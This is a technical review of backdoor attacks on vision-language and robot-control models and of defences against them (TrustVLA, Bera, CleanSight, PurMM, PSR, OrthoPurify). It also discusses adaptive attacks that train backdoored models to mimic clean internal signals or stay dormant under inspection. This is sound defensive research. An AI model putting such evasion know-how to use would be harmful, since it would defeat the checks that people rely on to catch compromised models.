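A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes the usual design as the vision encoder and language model of a VLM, plus an action decoder that converts the language model's output into movements. Developers train the model to imitate recorded demonstrations. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, writes movements as tokens, one at a time, like words. π0.5 produces continuous movements by flow matching, which gradually transforms random numbers into a planned sequence of movements.

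A VLA model may make hundreds of decisions during one task, and each movement changes what the camera sees next. False alarms add up. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean images and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 87% of 200-image tasks. The robot's mistakes add up too, because a wrong movement can leave it in a position unlike those in its training data. Li, Yin and colleagues warn that repeated corrections by a defence can also leave the robot in such unfamiliar positions.

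Delay matters because a correct decision may come too late to prevent a collision. Many VLA models also plan a sequence of movements, called an action chunk, and carry it out before processing a new image of the scene. If each chunk contains eight movements, a defence that checks the model's input can intervene only once every eight movements.

Blocking an input may itself be dangerous. A chatbot can withhold an answer, but a robot may be moving or holding something. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that abruptly cutting a humanoid's power can cause a catastrophic failure, so an emergency stop needs a fallback controller that keeps the robot balanced.

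There is also no fixed phrase to count, since a robot can fail in many ways. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, therefore define the ASR as the share of the robot's normal success that the trigger removes:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\mathrm{SR}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{SR}_{\text{trigger}}}{\mathrm{SR}_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

Here SR is the task success rate. If a robot succeeds in 90% of attempts without the trigger and 81% with it, the ASR is 10%.

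### How TrustVLA detects a trigger

TrustVLA measures how much evidence each token has accumulated at each layer of the language model. Like the logit lens, it multiplies the token's vector *h* by the model's output matrix *W* to get a score for every entry in a vocabulary of size *V*. It then converts the scores into evidence and uncertainty:

$$e_k=\exp\bigl((Wh)_k\bigr),\qquad E=\sum_{k=1}^{V}e_k,\qquad \mathrm{EU}=\frac{V}{E+2V}$$

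The formula is adapted from methods based on the Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. The epistemic uncertainty, EU, is close to 0.5 when there is little evidence and falls towards zero as evidence accumulates. EU isn't a calibrated probability. For example, adding the same amount to every score would lower EU without changing the model's softmax probabilities.

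In clean scenes, uncertainty varies across the image. Fu and colleagues found that triggers made it nearly uniform, an effect they call epistemic homogenization. They suggest that a trigger greatly increases the evidence at many tokens at once. For example, if two tokens have evidence of 2*V* and 8*V*, their uncertainties are 0.25 and 0.10. If a trigger multiplies the evidence at both by ten, the uncertainties fall to about 0.05 and 0.01, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.15 to about 0.03.

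TrustVLA standardises five statistics using clean episodes, adds them into a score, *R*, and flags an input if *R* exceeds a threshold. Two of the statistics measure how low the uncertainty is, two measure how much evidence has accumulated, and the fifth measures how much uncertainty varies across the image in the first layer. None directly measures whether uncertainty has become uniform in the later layers, so the system relies mostly on detecting unusually strong evidence.

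### The "compact causal footprint"

When the score is too high, TrustVLA looks for a small part of the image that accounts for it. It divides the attention each visual token receives in the late layers by the token's average over all layers, and shortlists the tokens with the highest ratios. For example, a trigger token that receives 0.1% of the attention on average but 0.5% in the late layers has a ratio of 5. A token for a bowl that the robot needs might receive 1% on average and 1.2% in the late layers, a ratio of only 1.2, so the trigger token ranks higher even though the bowl token receives more attention.

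TrustVLA then builds small candidate regions around the shortlisted tokens, masks each region temporarily and recalculates *R*. Fu and colleagues call a region *S* a compact causal footprint if it meets three conditions:

- It covers at most 16 of OpenVLA's 256 visual tokens, or about 6% of the image.
- The search can find it from tokens that gain attention in the late layers.
- Masking it returns the score to the normal range, so that *R*(image with *S* masked) ≤ τ, where τ is the detection threshold.

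"Causal" here refers only to the score. The third condition shows that the region causes the high score, but not that it caused the robot's wrong movement. An object could in principle affect the score without controlling the action.

Among the regions that pass, TrustVLA chooses one that lowers the score substantially without covering too much of the image. It fills this region with content based on the surroundings (inpainting), and the unchanged model chooses the robot's next movements from the repaired image. If no region passes, the system enters a fail-safe mode.

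### TrustVLA's results

Fu and colleagues tested OpenVLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. They used two attacks, BadVLA and INFUSE. Both leave the robot's normal performance almost intact but make it fail when a visual trigger appears, and INFUSE still works after the user fine-tunes the model on clean data. Each success rate in the table comes from 500 attempts.

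| Attack and task set | Clean success, undefended → TrustVLA | Triggered success, undefended → TrustVLA | ASR with TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, Spatial | 97.8 → 98.2 | 0 → 97.6 | 0.6 |
| BadVLA, Object | 98.6 → 99.0 | 0 → 90.6 | 8.5 |
| BadVLA, Goal | 98.0 → 97.8 | 0 → 88.6 | 9.4 |
| BadVLA, LIBERO-10 | 94.0 → 92.8 | 0 → 84.0 | 9.5 |
| INFUSE, Spatial | 97.6 → 97.4 | 0 → 97.4 | 0 |
| INFUSE, Object | 98.0 → 98.0 | 0 → 97.4 | 0.6 |
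| INFUSE, Goal | 95.8 → 95.0 | 0 → 93.4 | 1.7 |
| INFUSE, LIBERO-10 | 92.6 → 92.4 | 0 → 86.6 | 6.3 |

Compressing the image or adding noise left the attack success rate at 100%. TrustVLA detected 3,989 of 4,000 triggered episodes and raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean ones, so most of the remaining failures came after detection. When Fu and colleagues supplied the trigger's true location for BadVLA, average success rose from 90.2% to 96.1%, which means that finding the right region is a larger problem than filling it in.

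Choosing the region to mask by attention alone worked less well than the full method. In a separate BadVLA test, it gave an average triggered success rate of 74.0%, compared with 88.4% for the full method. CleanSight has no equivalent test.

OpenVLA took about 0.1 seconds to choose an action. TrustVLA added an average of 6 to 21 milliseconds per decision in clean episodes and 16 to 50 in triggered ones. The search for a region ran on only 3% to 8% of decisions in triggered episodes, so if it accounts for the extra time in those episodes, each search took roughly 0.4 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for slow tabletop work but not for a robot that has to avoid a moving person.

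### Transfer to π0.5 and a physical robot

π0.5 generates movements differently from OpenVLA, but it also has a language model, so Fu and colleagues could calculate the same kind of evidence score. In simulation, TrustVLA reduced BadVLA's ASR from over 99% to 0.4% on Spatial, 6.0% on Object, 11.8% on Goal and 24.1% on LIBERO-10. On LIBERO-10, the robot succeeded in 60.6% of triggered attempts, compared with 79.8% for the backdoored model without a trigger. The π0.5 results do not include clean success with the defence switched on.

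Another test used a physical arm, with a purple wooden block as the trigger and 30 attempts per task. In one task, the robot had to put artificial strawberries in a bowl. The backdoored model succeeded 17 times without the trigger, once with it, and 15 times with both the trigger and TrustVLA. In a block-stacking task, the corresponding figures were 28, 1 and 24.

### A small test against an informed attacker

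Fu and colleagues also trained BadVLA models to make the detector's measurements for triggered images resemble those for clean ones. They tried two strengths of this training on the Spatial tasks, with 50 triggered and 50 clean attempts for each. TrustVLA detected every triggered attempt and raised no false alarms. The ASR was 6.3% at one strength and zero at the other.

This is limited evidence of robustness. The attacker tried to fool the detector but not the search for the trigger region, and the results don't show how closely the triggered measurements matched the clean ones. The two models had also trained for different lengths of time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the strength of the evasion training. Fu and colleagues don't claim robustness against attackers who both imitate normal evidence and prevent localisation.

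### A separate test with different attacks

*TMT* (2026), which introduces a competing detector, tested TrustVLA's detector on OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA. It added two attacks with different effects. GoBA makes the robot pursue another goal when a particular physical object is present. DropVLA makes the gripper open when a red dot appears in the image and the instruction contains a certain word.

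The table shows the percentage of triggered attempts that TrustVLA detected, followed by the percentage of clean attempts it wrongly flagged. In the "new tasks" tests, the detector learned from clean examples of three tasks and was tested on seven others.

| Attack | New tasks | Familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100; 0.6 | 100; 0.2 |
| GoBA | 18.0; 50.9 | 18.6; 22.2 |
| DropVLA | 0.4; 0.4 | 10.0; 21.9 |

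TrustVLA does not claim to cover text triggers, which may excuse some of its DropVLA misses. The GoBA result is more serious, because Fu and colleagues include physical objects among the triggers they intend to detect. On a physical robot, TrustVLA detected none of the GoBA attacks and raised false alarms in 8.3% of clean attempts. The *TMT* team adapted TrustVLA for comparison with their own method, so their version may not have been the best possible, but it reproduced the near-perfect results on BadVLA.

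BadVLA may simply be easy to detect. It separates triggered images from clean ones inside the model and disrupts the robot's behaviour, whereas GoBA makes the robot move sensibly towards the wrong goal. ReDiffuser, a general method for spotting unusual robot behaviour, detected every BadVLA attack on new tasks but only 15.1% of GoBA attacks.

TMT's own detector learns what clean input tokens look like and how they normally change from one layer to the next. On new tasks, it detected 83.4% of GoBA attacks, with false alarms in 8.6% of clean attempts, and 73.6% of DropVLA attacks, with no false alarms. However, it chose which layer to monitor after flagging an attack on a familiar task. Without that layer check, it detected only 0.6% of GoBA attacks on new tasks. Its DropVLA alarms also came an average of 5.7 decisions after the trigger appeared, when the robot might already have dropped an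 object.

### How Bera removes a trigger

*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Bera, a defence that looks for triggers in the vision encoder. In the paper's examples, clean and triggered images produced similar attention in the shallow layers, but in the deeper layers of the triggered cases, attention moved from the object to the trigger.

Bera first uses clean, successful episodes to learn the normal distribution of visual features in the final layer. For each new visual token *b*ⱼ, it calculates a squared distance from the mean μ:

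$$s_j=(b_j-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(b_j-\mu)$$

The covariance matrix Σ records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. Bera treats a token as suspicious if its distance exceeds a threshold. It also groups tokens by the attention they receive in the middle and late layers, and selects the group with the highest average in each layer. It masks only tokens that meet both criteria, then uses a masked autoencoder to rebuild those parts of the image.

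Bera sorts the tokens into six groups to match the six joints of the robot arm. Li, Fu and colleagues give no evidence that attention in an image should divide in the same way, so the number of groups may need adjusting for other models.

The tests used OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA on four physical tasks, such as lifting a cube and shaking hands, with 30 attempts per condition. The trigger was a checkerboard covering 10% of the view, and ASR was the share of attempts in which the robot performed the attacker's unsafe action. The defence reduced ASR from 90–97% to 3–13%, and clean success fell by at most one attempt in 30. The diffusion-based image cleaners ZIP and SampDetox left ASR between 33% and 93%.

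On DexGraspVLA, the robot completed an average of 74.2% of triggered attempts with Bera, compared with 85.8% of clean ones. The attacker's action still occurred in 8.3% of triggered attempts. The remaining 17.5% failed in other ways, only slightly more than the 14.2% of clean attempts that failed. The study includes no test against an informed attacker and no measurements of delay.

### Different signals, similar repairs

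| | TrustVLA | Bera |
|---|---|---|
| Where it looks | Language model | Vision encoder |
| Main sign of a trigger | Unusual evidence and uncertainty across layers | Unusual visual features in the final layer |
| Use of attention | Finds tokens that gain attention in the late layers | Finds tokens with the most attention in the middle and late layers |
| Check before repair | Masking must return the score to normal | The two signals must agree |

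TrustVLA's attention ratio can find a trigger that attracts less attention than an ordinary object, while Bera works only if the trigger is in the highest-attention group. Bera also depends on the backdoor affecting the vision encoder, so it could miss a backdoor planted only in the connector, as could the CLIP detectors.

The two studies differ on which layers are critical. Bera's examples suggest the deeper layers of the encoder, whereas in TrustVLA's tests attention to the trigger peaked in the language model's middle layers for the INFUSE attack and in its middle to deep layers for BadVLA. Three researchers worked on both methods, so the two are not fully independent evidence that focusing on attention generalises.

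### Triggers that look as if they belong

Both methods depend on being able to remove the trigger without disrupting the task. Bera was less effective when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which fitted naturally into the scene. TrustVLA's failures on LIBERO-10 were concentrated in cluttered tasks where the robot had to place objects close to other objects.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose a defence for industrial arms in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*. It first separates the objects needed for the task from the background, so that it doesn't alter them. It then uses the model's attention to find suspicious background areas and removes them from the image. In a sorting task, the robot succeeded in all five triggered attempts with this defence and in none after fine-tuning on clean data. The defence slowed the arm only slightly. In ten minutes,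 an arm controlled by a small onboard computer completed 29 cycles with it and 32 without it. But an attacker could put the trigger on one of the objects being sorted, which the defence leaves untouched.

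## Do the defences hold against attackers who know them?

An attacker who knows a defence can adapt to it, for example by putting the trigger on an object that the defence leaves untouched. Most attacks tested so far were not adapted to the defence. CleanSight, Trap on Text and PurMM have each passed a few tests against informed attackers, as TrustVLA did on robots, but in every case the team that designed the defence also designed the attacks. These tests rule out some simple ways to evade the defences but do not show that evasion is impossible.

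### Why fixed attacks say little

The BadNet, Blended, ISSBA and WaNet attacks date from 2017 to 2021, several years before these defences. Their designers had no reason to keep a VLM's attention looking normal, or to make the attacker's answer depend on the question. Stopping these attacks therefore shows only that a defence works against attackers who didn't take it into account.

Research on adversarial perturbations shows how misleading such results can be. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, even though the designers had tried to test them against informed attackers. Of one of these defences, the paper says that a test against an unaware attacker is interesting only as a sanity check. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns malicious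 instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, rates fixed attacks slightly higher, as a useful baseline that often fails to account for how a resourceful attacker would adapt.

Backdoor defences are particularly vulnerable to attackers who know them, because nothing intrinsic separates a trigger from an ordinary image feature. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) give the example of a classifier trained on unpoisoned ImageNet data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make it answer "tennis ball", much as a trigger would. They conclude that every backdoor defence must assume something about the data or the attack, and that each assumption creates a natural way for the defence to fail.

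One older family of defences relied on the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in a network's internal features. These defences worked against a broad range of attacks until researchers designed backdoors to violate that assumption. The newer defences also rely on assumptions. CleanSight relies on unusual attention to the image, PurMM on a small group of tokens with high attention in the deeper layers, and Trap on Text on replies that ignore the question.

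Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers almost never test them against attackers who know the defence. When the review team re-evaluated selected defences under harder conditions, the results were substantially worse than the published ones. The CleanSight, Trap on Text and PurMM teams did more than most to test their defences against attackers who know them.

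### What a convincing test requires

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defence is fully specified. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, the attacker can adapt the attack to the new version.

The defences assume different attackers, so they need different tests. CleanSight assumes an attacker who runs the whole fine-tuning process and can try to shape the model's attention directly. Trap on Text assumes an attacker who only supplies data, so a fair test would let the attacker choose any images, questions and answers but not change the training procedure.

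A test also has to give the attacker a real chance of success. Tramèr and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when an adaptive attack does no better than an ordinary one, since knowing the defence should almost always help. Such a result suggests that the adaptive attack doesn't suit the defence. A convincing backdoor test would therefore measure whether the attacker hid the intended signal, and how much doing so weakened the backdoor. Without those measurements, a low ASR could mean either that the defence is strong or that the attacker hid the signal poorly.

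A defence's worst result is more informative than its average. Suppose a team trains ten backdoored models to evade a defence, and the ASR is zero for nine of them and 60% for the tenth. The average is 6%, but a real attacker would release the tenth model.

Finally, the people testing a defence should want to break it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent considerable resources attacking twelve defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Such attackers can keep adjusting their inputs to a finished model, while a backdoor attacker has to do much of the work before releasing the model. The same failure rate may therefore not apply to backdoor defences, but the gap between the designers'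 results and the later ones is a reason for caution.

### CleanSight's three tests

Zhang and colleagues tested CleanSight against attackers who knew how it detects triggered inputs and masks visual tokens. They combined three evasion strategies with the BadNet, Blended and ISSBA backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each cell in the table shows, in per cent, the ASR without CleanSight, the ASR with it, and the share of triggered inputs it detected.

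| What the attacker tried to hide | BadNet | Blended | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attention to the image | 100 → 0; 100 | 99.6 → 0; 100 | 98.4 → 7.4; 93 |
| Extra attention and the overall distance from clean examples | 88.4 → 0; 95 | 98.8 → 0; 100 | 52.7 → 4.2; 92 |
| Peaks of attention on particular visual tokens | 89.4 → 0; 100 | 97.6 → 0; 100 | 100 → 0; 100 |

CleanSight reduced the attack success rate to zero in seven of the nine cases and to at most 7.4% in the other two. Its false alarm rate on clean inputs was between 0% and 8%.

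The detector probably caused the two ISSBA failures. In the first test it missed 7% of triggered inputs, which would give an ASR of about 7% if nearly all of them produced the attacker's phrase. In the second it missed 8%, and 8% of 52.7% is 4.2%, which matches the measured ASR. The mask therefore seems to have worked on almost every input that reached it.

The third strategy targeted the mask. Zhang and colleagues say it failed because the model must still attend to the trigger at some point, which leaves enough of a signal to find the trigger. A simpler possibility is that CleanSight's default threshold is so low that evenly spread attention could make it mask the whole image, including the trigger. That would stop the attack but could also damage the answer, and the adaptive tests do not measure the quality of answers to triggered images.

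For BadNet and Blended, the informed attackers did no better than ordinary ones, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as a warning sign. Zhang and colleagues report one version of each strategy and do not show how much it changed the model's attention. No strategy targeted the detector and the mask together. The tests also omit TrojVLM, the attack CleanSight was least effective against even when the attacker did not try to evade it.

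### Trap on Text's two tests

Rong and colleagues first varied the attacker's answer by training the model on several refusals with the same meaning, such as "I'm not able to help with this question" and "I'm sorry, but I can't give you an answer", instead of one fixed refusal. This was meant to defeat the search for a phrase that appears in the replies to both the real and the scrambled question. Trap on Text still cut the attack success rate from 97.67% to 3.78% for BadNet and from 99.31% to 4.54% for Blended.

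Rong and colleagues say the method still recognises replies with the same meaning. But its published rule flags an input only if the two replies share a phrase, so in most cases they must have shared one. Either the model usually gave the same refusal both times, or its different refusals overlapped enough to match. An attacker whose replies varied more might evade detection more often.

The second test split the trigger between the image and the text by adding an unrelated word to the question. The defence cut the ASR from 32.02% to 4.46% for BadNet and from 21.76% to 0.69% for Blended, but the final figures are low partly because this attack was weak even without a defence. For BadNet, about one in seven of the attacks that worked without the defence still worked with it, compared with one in 26 in the test with varied wording.

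It is also surprising that Trap on Text caught most of these attacks. Scrambling the question removes the extra word, so a backdoor that needed both the word and the image trigger should stop working, and the reply should change as it does for a clean image. The image trigger may often have been enough by itself, but Rong and colleagues do not report how often it worked without the word. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the defence detects triggers that need both.

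Clean accuracy was the same with and without Trap on Text in both tests. The attacks fit the threat model, since someone who only supplies data could carry them out. But the tests cover only two ways to evade the method, and there is no sign that the team refined either one after seeing the results.

### PurMM and DiSP

Jiang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could evade PurMM by spreading the model's attention over several triggers in the same image. On LLaVA with ScienceQA, the ASR after PurMM was 2.93% with two triggers in fixed positions and 3.57% with three in random positions, compared with 0.84% for a single trigger. Accuracy on triggered images stayed at 82% or higher. Clean accuracy was about 4 points lower than in the single-trigger test.

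Jiang and colleagues conclude that attackers cannot feasibly evade PurMM by dispersing attention, but these results do not support so strong a conclusion. PurMM removes every token in its high-attention group, wherever it is in the image, so extra copies of a small trigger are not an especially hard test. The attacks changed only the number and position of the triggers and did not train the model to hide its attention. An attacker could presumably do that under the threat model, in which the attacker uploads a finished model. The results also omit the attack success rate without the defence for attacks with several triggers.

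The team ran these tests on the model and dataset where PurMM had worked best. PurMM was much weaker on InternVL, so an attacker there would have less need to adapt. Jiang and colleagues leave resistance to more sophisticated adaptive attacks for future work.

Wan and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows the defence in the main text of their DiSP paper. They varied the trigger, but not to defeat DiSP. Their threat model lets the attacker change the training data in any way, but not the training procedure. A proper test would give that attacker full knowledge of how DiSP chooses which visual tokens to mask and how it rewrites the answers.

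### Does hiding the attention shift destroy the backdoor?

Zhang and colleagues give a general reason to expect CleanSight to hold. They argue that a backdoor must redirect attention towards the trigger tokens to produce the attacker's answer. If they are right, an attacker who fully conceals this shift also disables the backdoor, so greater skill would not help attackers much.

Some evidence suggests that hiding a backdoor from detection also weakens it. Flattening LLaVA's attention over the image stopped an ordinary backdoor from working. In the second adaptive test, trying to evade detection reduced ISSBA's attack success rate without a defence from 98.8% to 52.7%, and BadNet's from 100% to 88.4%. CleanSight missed 5% of the BadNet inputs in that test, but none of the missed inputs produced the attacker's phrase, so BadNet apparently escaped detection there only when the backdoor failed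 to activate.

In the first test, however, the undefended ISSBA attack was almost as strong as before, and nearly all of the inputs that CleanSight missed seem to have produced the phrase. A trigger can therefore work while attention stays within the detector's limits, at least on a small share of images. The attempt to hide weakened the undefended attack substantially in only three of the nine cases. In the other six, it lowered the ASR by at most 2.4 points, although Zhang and colleagues describe the weakening as common to all three strategies.

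The third test also seems to conflict with the flattening experiment. If spreading attention evenly destroys a backdoor, an attacker who did this should have been left with a backdoor that rarely fired, but the undefended ASR was between 89% and 100%. Perhaps the attacker evened out the attention only slightly. Or perhaps an attacker can train a backdoor to work with more even attention, in which case flattening an ordinary backdoor's attention shows only that that backdoor depends on uneven attention. Measuring attention in the adaptive models would show which explanation is right.

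Other attacks give further reason for doubt. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that TrojVLM shifts attention only mildly, yet it succeeded at least 94.9% of the time without a defence. CleanSight's detector also performed poorly in the InertiaGuard tests on models that write out their reasoning.

The argument would be much stronger if the success of an attack depended on attention by definition. Khaddaj and colleagues show what such a link looks like, in a method for finding poisoned training data. Let *g*(*k*) measure how strongly a classifier gives the attacker's label to triggered images when its training set contains *k* poisoned examples. They define the trigger's strength as the effect of adding one more:

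$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

Adding up the strengths for *n* poisoned examples gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}s(k)=g(n)-g(0)$$

The right-hand side is the total effect of the poisoning. If *g* is a probability that rises from 0.01 to 0.91 with 30 poisoned examples, the average strength is 0.03. An attacker therefore cannot make the strength zero throughout and still have a working backdoor. The defence still has to assume that no ordinary feature in the data is stronger than the trigger.

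No such equation connects a backdoor's success to the ratio that CleanSight measures, so evidence for that link has to come from experiments. Nine attempts to defeat the defence, all by its own designers, failed or mostly failed, but this doesn't establish that every other attempt would fail.

### When inspection differs from deployment

A defender may also inspect a model under conditions that differ from those in which people use it. In *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (November 2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CleanSight, reported a backdoor that was inactive under inspection conditions. CleanSight's AUROC was only 0.58 under those conditions, and it still barely detected the backdoor under deployment conditions, with an AUROC of 0.60.

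The first figure does not contradict the argument about attention, because an inactive backdoor does not have to redirect attention. The second is harder to reconcile with the claim that CleanSight can detect any working backdoor, although the backdoor may leave other signs that a different detector could find. A clean result applies only to the conditions of the test. It is safer to calibrate and test a detector on the system exactly as it will run, and to repeat the test whenever the system's configuration changes.

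Defenders who clean images with a diffusion model must get that model from a trusted source. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can compromise a purifying diffusion model while it continues to work normally on clean inputs. CleanSight and PurMM need no second model, but a defender using CleanSight still has to be sure that the 200 reference examples contain no triggers.

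## What do the defences cost, and how much do the tests cover?

A defence that works in tests can still be impractical if it slows every reply, blocks too many ordinary questions or needs access that the defender doesn't have. Repairing the weights once avoids extra computation for every reply, but only defenders who have the weights can do it. Most of the tests cover a narrow range of attacks.

### Access, clean data and running time

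| Method | Access the defender needs | Trusted clean examples | Extra work per query | Aim for a triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP, SampDetox | The image and a diffusion model | None | Many passes through the diffusion model | Normal answer |
| Trap on Text | Probabilities for every word of the reply | None, though setting its thresholds may take some | A second full reply | Block |
| CleanSight | Attention inside the model | 200 | 50% more time | Normal answer |
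| PurMM | Attention and visual tokens | None | 219% more time | Normal answer |
| TrustVLA | Internal vectors and attention | Clean robot episodes | 6–21 ms on a decision of about 100 ms | Normal movement, or a fail-safe mode |
| DiSP | Weights and the full training set | None | None after retraining | Normal answer |
| PSR | Weights, before and after fine-tuning | 256 | None | Normal answer |
| OrthoPurify | Weights, before and after fine-tuning | 64 | None | Normal answer |

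Yang and colleagues timed CleanSight and PurMM on a backdoored LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the same 512 photographs and a single graphics processor (GPU). A caption took 1.47 seconds without a defence, 2.20 seconds with CleanSight and 4.69 seconds with PurMM. For a million captions processed one at a time, CleanSight would add about 200 hours of GPU time and PurMM about 900.

PurMM more than triples the running time, which is more than expected from running the model twice. Part of the delay may arise because PurMM and CleanSight both have to read attention weights, which the fastest attention software does not store. A company could probably also speed up the official code, which was written for research. CleanSight does more work on inputs it flags, so its running time may depend on whether the timed images contained triggers, which the paper doesn't report.

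Zhang and colleagues give no running times for the image cleaners. Their settings for SampDetox imply about 140 denoising steps for each image before the VLM runs.

The last column shows what each method is meant to do, and the evidence that it succeeds varies. The main results for PSR, OrthoPurify and DiSP show only that the attacker's output disappeared and that performance on clean inputs held up.

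### False alarms when triggers are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 queries, 100 of which contain a trigger. A detector that catches every trigger but also flags 2% of clean inputs would raise about 20,000 false alarms (999,900 × 0.02). Only about one in 201 flagged inputs would contain a trigger.

If the service blocks flagged inputs, about 20,000 people with harmless questions get no answer. If the model normally answers 62.6% of questions correctly, roughly its clean VQAv2 score in CleanSight's BadNet test, blocking would remove about 12,500 correct answers on average and lower accuracy by 1.25 points.

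Pruning flagged inputs does much less damage. When Zhang and colleagues pruned every input in the same test, the clean score fell from 62.6 to 52.5. Pruning only 2% of inputs would therefore lower the average by about 0.2 points.

That estimate assumes false alarms occur on typical inputs. Clean images that attract unusual attention may be those where small details matter most, such as a page of text or a medical scan, and pruning could harm answers about them more. In addition, the measured false alarm rate for this model was 4%, which doubles both figures.

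A service that wants to block inputs needs a much lower false alarm rate. To keep false alarms to 100 in this example, the detector could flag only 0.01% of clean inputs. CleanSight's 200 clean examples are far too few to set such a threshold, because each one makes up 0.5% of the set. Setting it from data would take well over 10,000 examples. Trap on Text may have the same problem, but its false alarm rate is unknown.

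### How PSR repairs the connector

Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), which Liu and colleagues released in September 2026, replaces part of the backdoored connector with the original. It relies on what they call projection fragility. When they slightly disturbed the weights of LLaVA's connector, errors on clean images rose more in three backdoored versions than in a clean one.

PSR works on channels. A channel is one of the numbers that a connector layer outputs, together with the row of weights and the bias that produce it. PSR multiplies the output of channel *i* by θᵢ(1 + δᵢ), where θᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 and δᵢ is a disturbance of at most 1.6%. It then alternates between two steps:

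$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{|\delta_i|\le 0.016}L(\theta,\delta),\qquad \min_{0\le\theta_i\le 1}\;L(\theta,\delta^{*})+0.5\,L(\theta,0)+0.006\sum_i\theta_i$$

Here *L* is the model's error on 256 clean examples. The left step searches for the most harmful disturbance. The right step adjusts the scores to reduce that harm, while a small penalty pushes all scores down. Fragile channels should end up with the lowest scores.

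After 1,000 rounds, PSR resets the weights and biases of the lowest-scoring 30% of channels in each layer to their original values. The other channels keep their fine-tuned values.

The tests covered the six standard attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, for both captioning and question answering. PSR reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 1.7% or less in all 24 cases. Clean CIDEr scores fell by at most 4.7 points. Clean VQAv2 scores fell by at most 2 points, except for the LLaVA model backdoored with VLOOD, which fell from 41.6 to 26.6. That model was already badly damaged before the defence was applied, since the other backdoored LLaVA models scored about 74.

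Choosing channels by score mattered less on LLaVA than the idea of fragile channels would suggest. Resetting a random 30% of channels reduced BadNet's ASR on LLaVA captions to 0.7%, about the same as PSR's 0.8%. This choice mattered more on Qwen3-VL, where random resetting left an ASR of 53.5% and PSR left 0.9%.

Resetting every channel is simpler and removes a backdoor that is only in the connector, but it also removes everything the connector learned in fine-tuning. On Qwen3-VL, the CIDEr score was 68.8 after a full reset, compared with 123 to 126 after PSR.

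### How OrthoPurify repairs the connector

OrthoPurify, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, removes part of the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix. This change is Δ*W* = *W* − *W*₀, where *W*₀ is the original matrix and *W* is the suspect one. OrthoPurify uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simple parts, to find the directions in which the change is largest, and keeps the top ten.

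The defender then has to identify which of these directions belong to the ordinary task. They do this by fine-tuning a copy of the original connector on 64 clean examples for eight steps and finding the top ten directions of that change too. The copy is far from fully trained, but its main directions settle within the first few steps.

OrthoPurify compares the two sets using principal angles. An angle of 0° means that both changes share a direction, and 90° means that a direction in one is absent from the other. In an analysis of the top five directions, most angles were below 30°, but one was above 70° for each of the six attacks. OrthoPurify treats any direction with an angle above 50° as "hijacked" by the backdoor and subtracts it:

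$$W_{\text{repaired}}=W-\Delta W\,D\,D^{\top}$$

The columns of *D* are the hijacked directions. For example, if one row of Δ*W* is (3, 1) and the hijacked direction is (0, 1), the formula subtracts (0, 1) and leaves a change of (3, 0).

A control test supports OrthoPurify's choice of directions. For each attack on LLaVA captions, OrthoPurify removed three to seven directions, and the ASR fell to zero. Removing the same number at random from the top ten left an average ASR of 37% to 71%, depending on the attack. Keeping only the hijacked directions gave a low ASR, so the backdoor also depends on parts of the change that serve the ordinary task.

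OrthoPurify reduced the ASR to zero for all six attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, for both captions and questions. With 512 test images per case, a true ASR of up to about 0.6% could still produce a zero. Clean performance fell most for VLOOD on LLaVA, from 70.2 to 61.4 on VQAv2. In some cases the repair improved clean performance, most clearly for TrojVLM on LLaVA, where the CIDEr score rose from 107.7 to 130.1.

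The method finds directions to remove in clean models too, so it does not reveal whether a model has a backdoor. Yang and colleagues suggest applying it to any fine-tuned model as a precaution. Doing so usually did no harm, but it lowered one clean LLaVA model's VQAv2 score from 71.0 to 66.9.

### Repair compared with defence on every query

The whole OrthoPurify procedure took about 50 seconds on one GPU. At the measured speeds, its total running time is lower than PurMM's after about 16 queries and lower than CleanSight's after about 68. Liu and colleagues give no running time for PSR, but it probably takes longer than OrthoPurify because it runs for 1,000 rounds, compared with OrthoPurify's eight training steps.

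Repair was also more effective in the one direct comparison, where Yang and colleagues found that only OrthoPurify stopped TrojVLM completely. The PSR paper includes no comparison with inference-time defences, and neither paper tests Trap on Text.

Unlike CleanSight and PurMM, both repairs need the original weights. They also need suitable clean data. When OrthoPurify used Flickr30k examples to repair a BadNet model trained on COCO, the ASR was still zero, but the CIDEr was 111.8 instead of 125.9.

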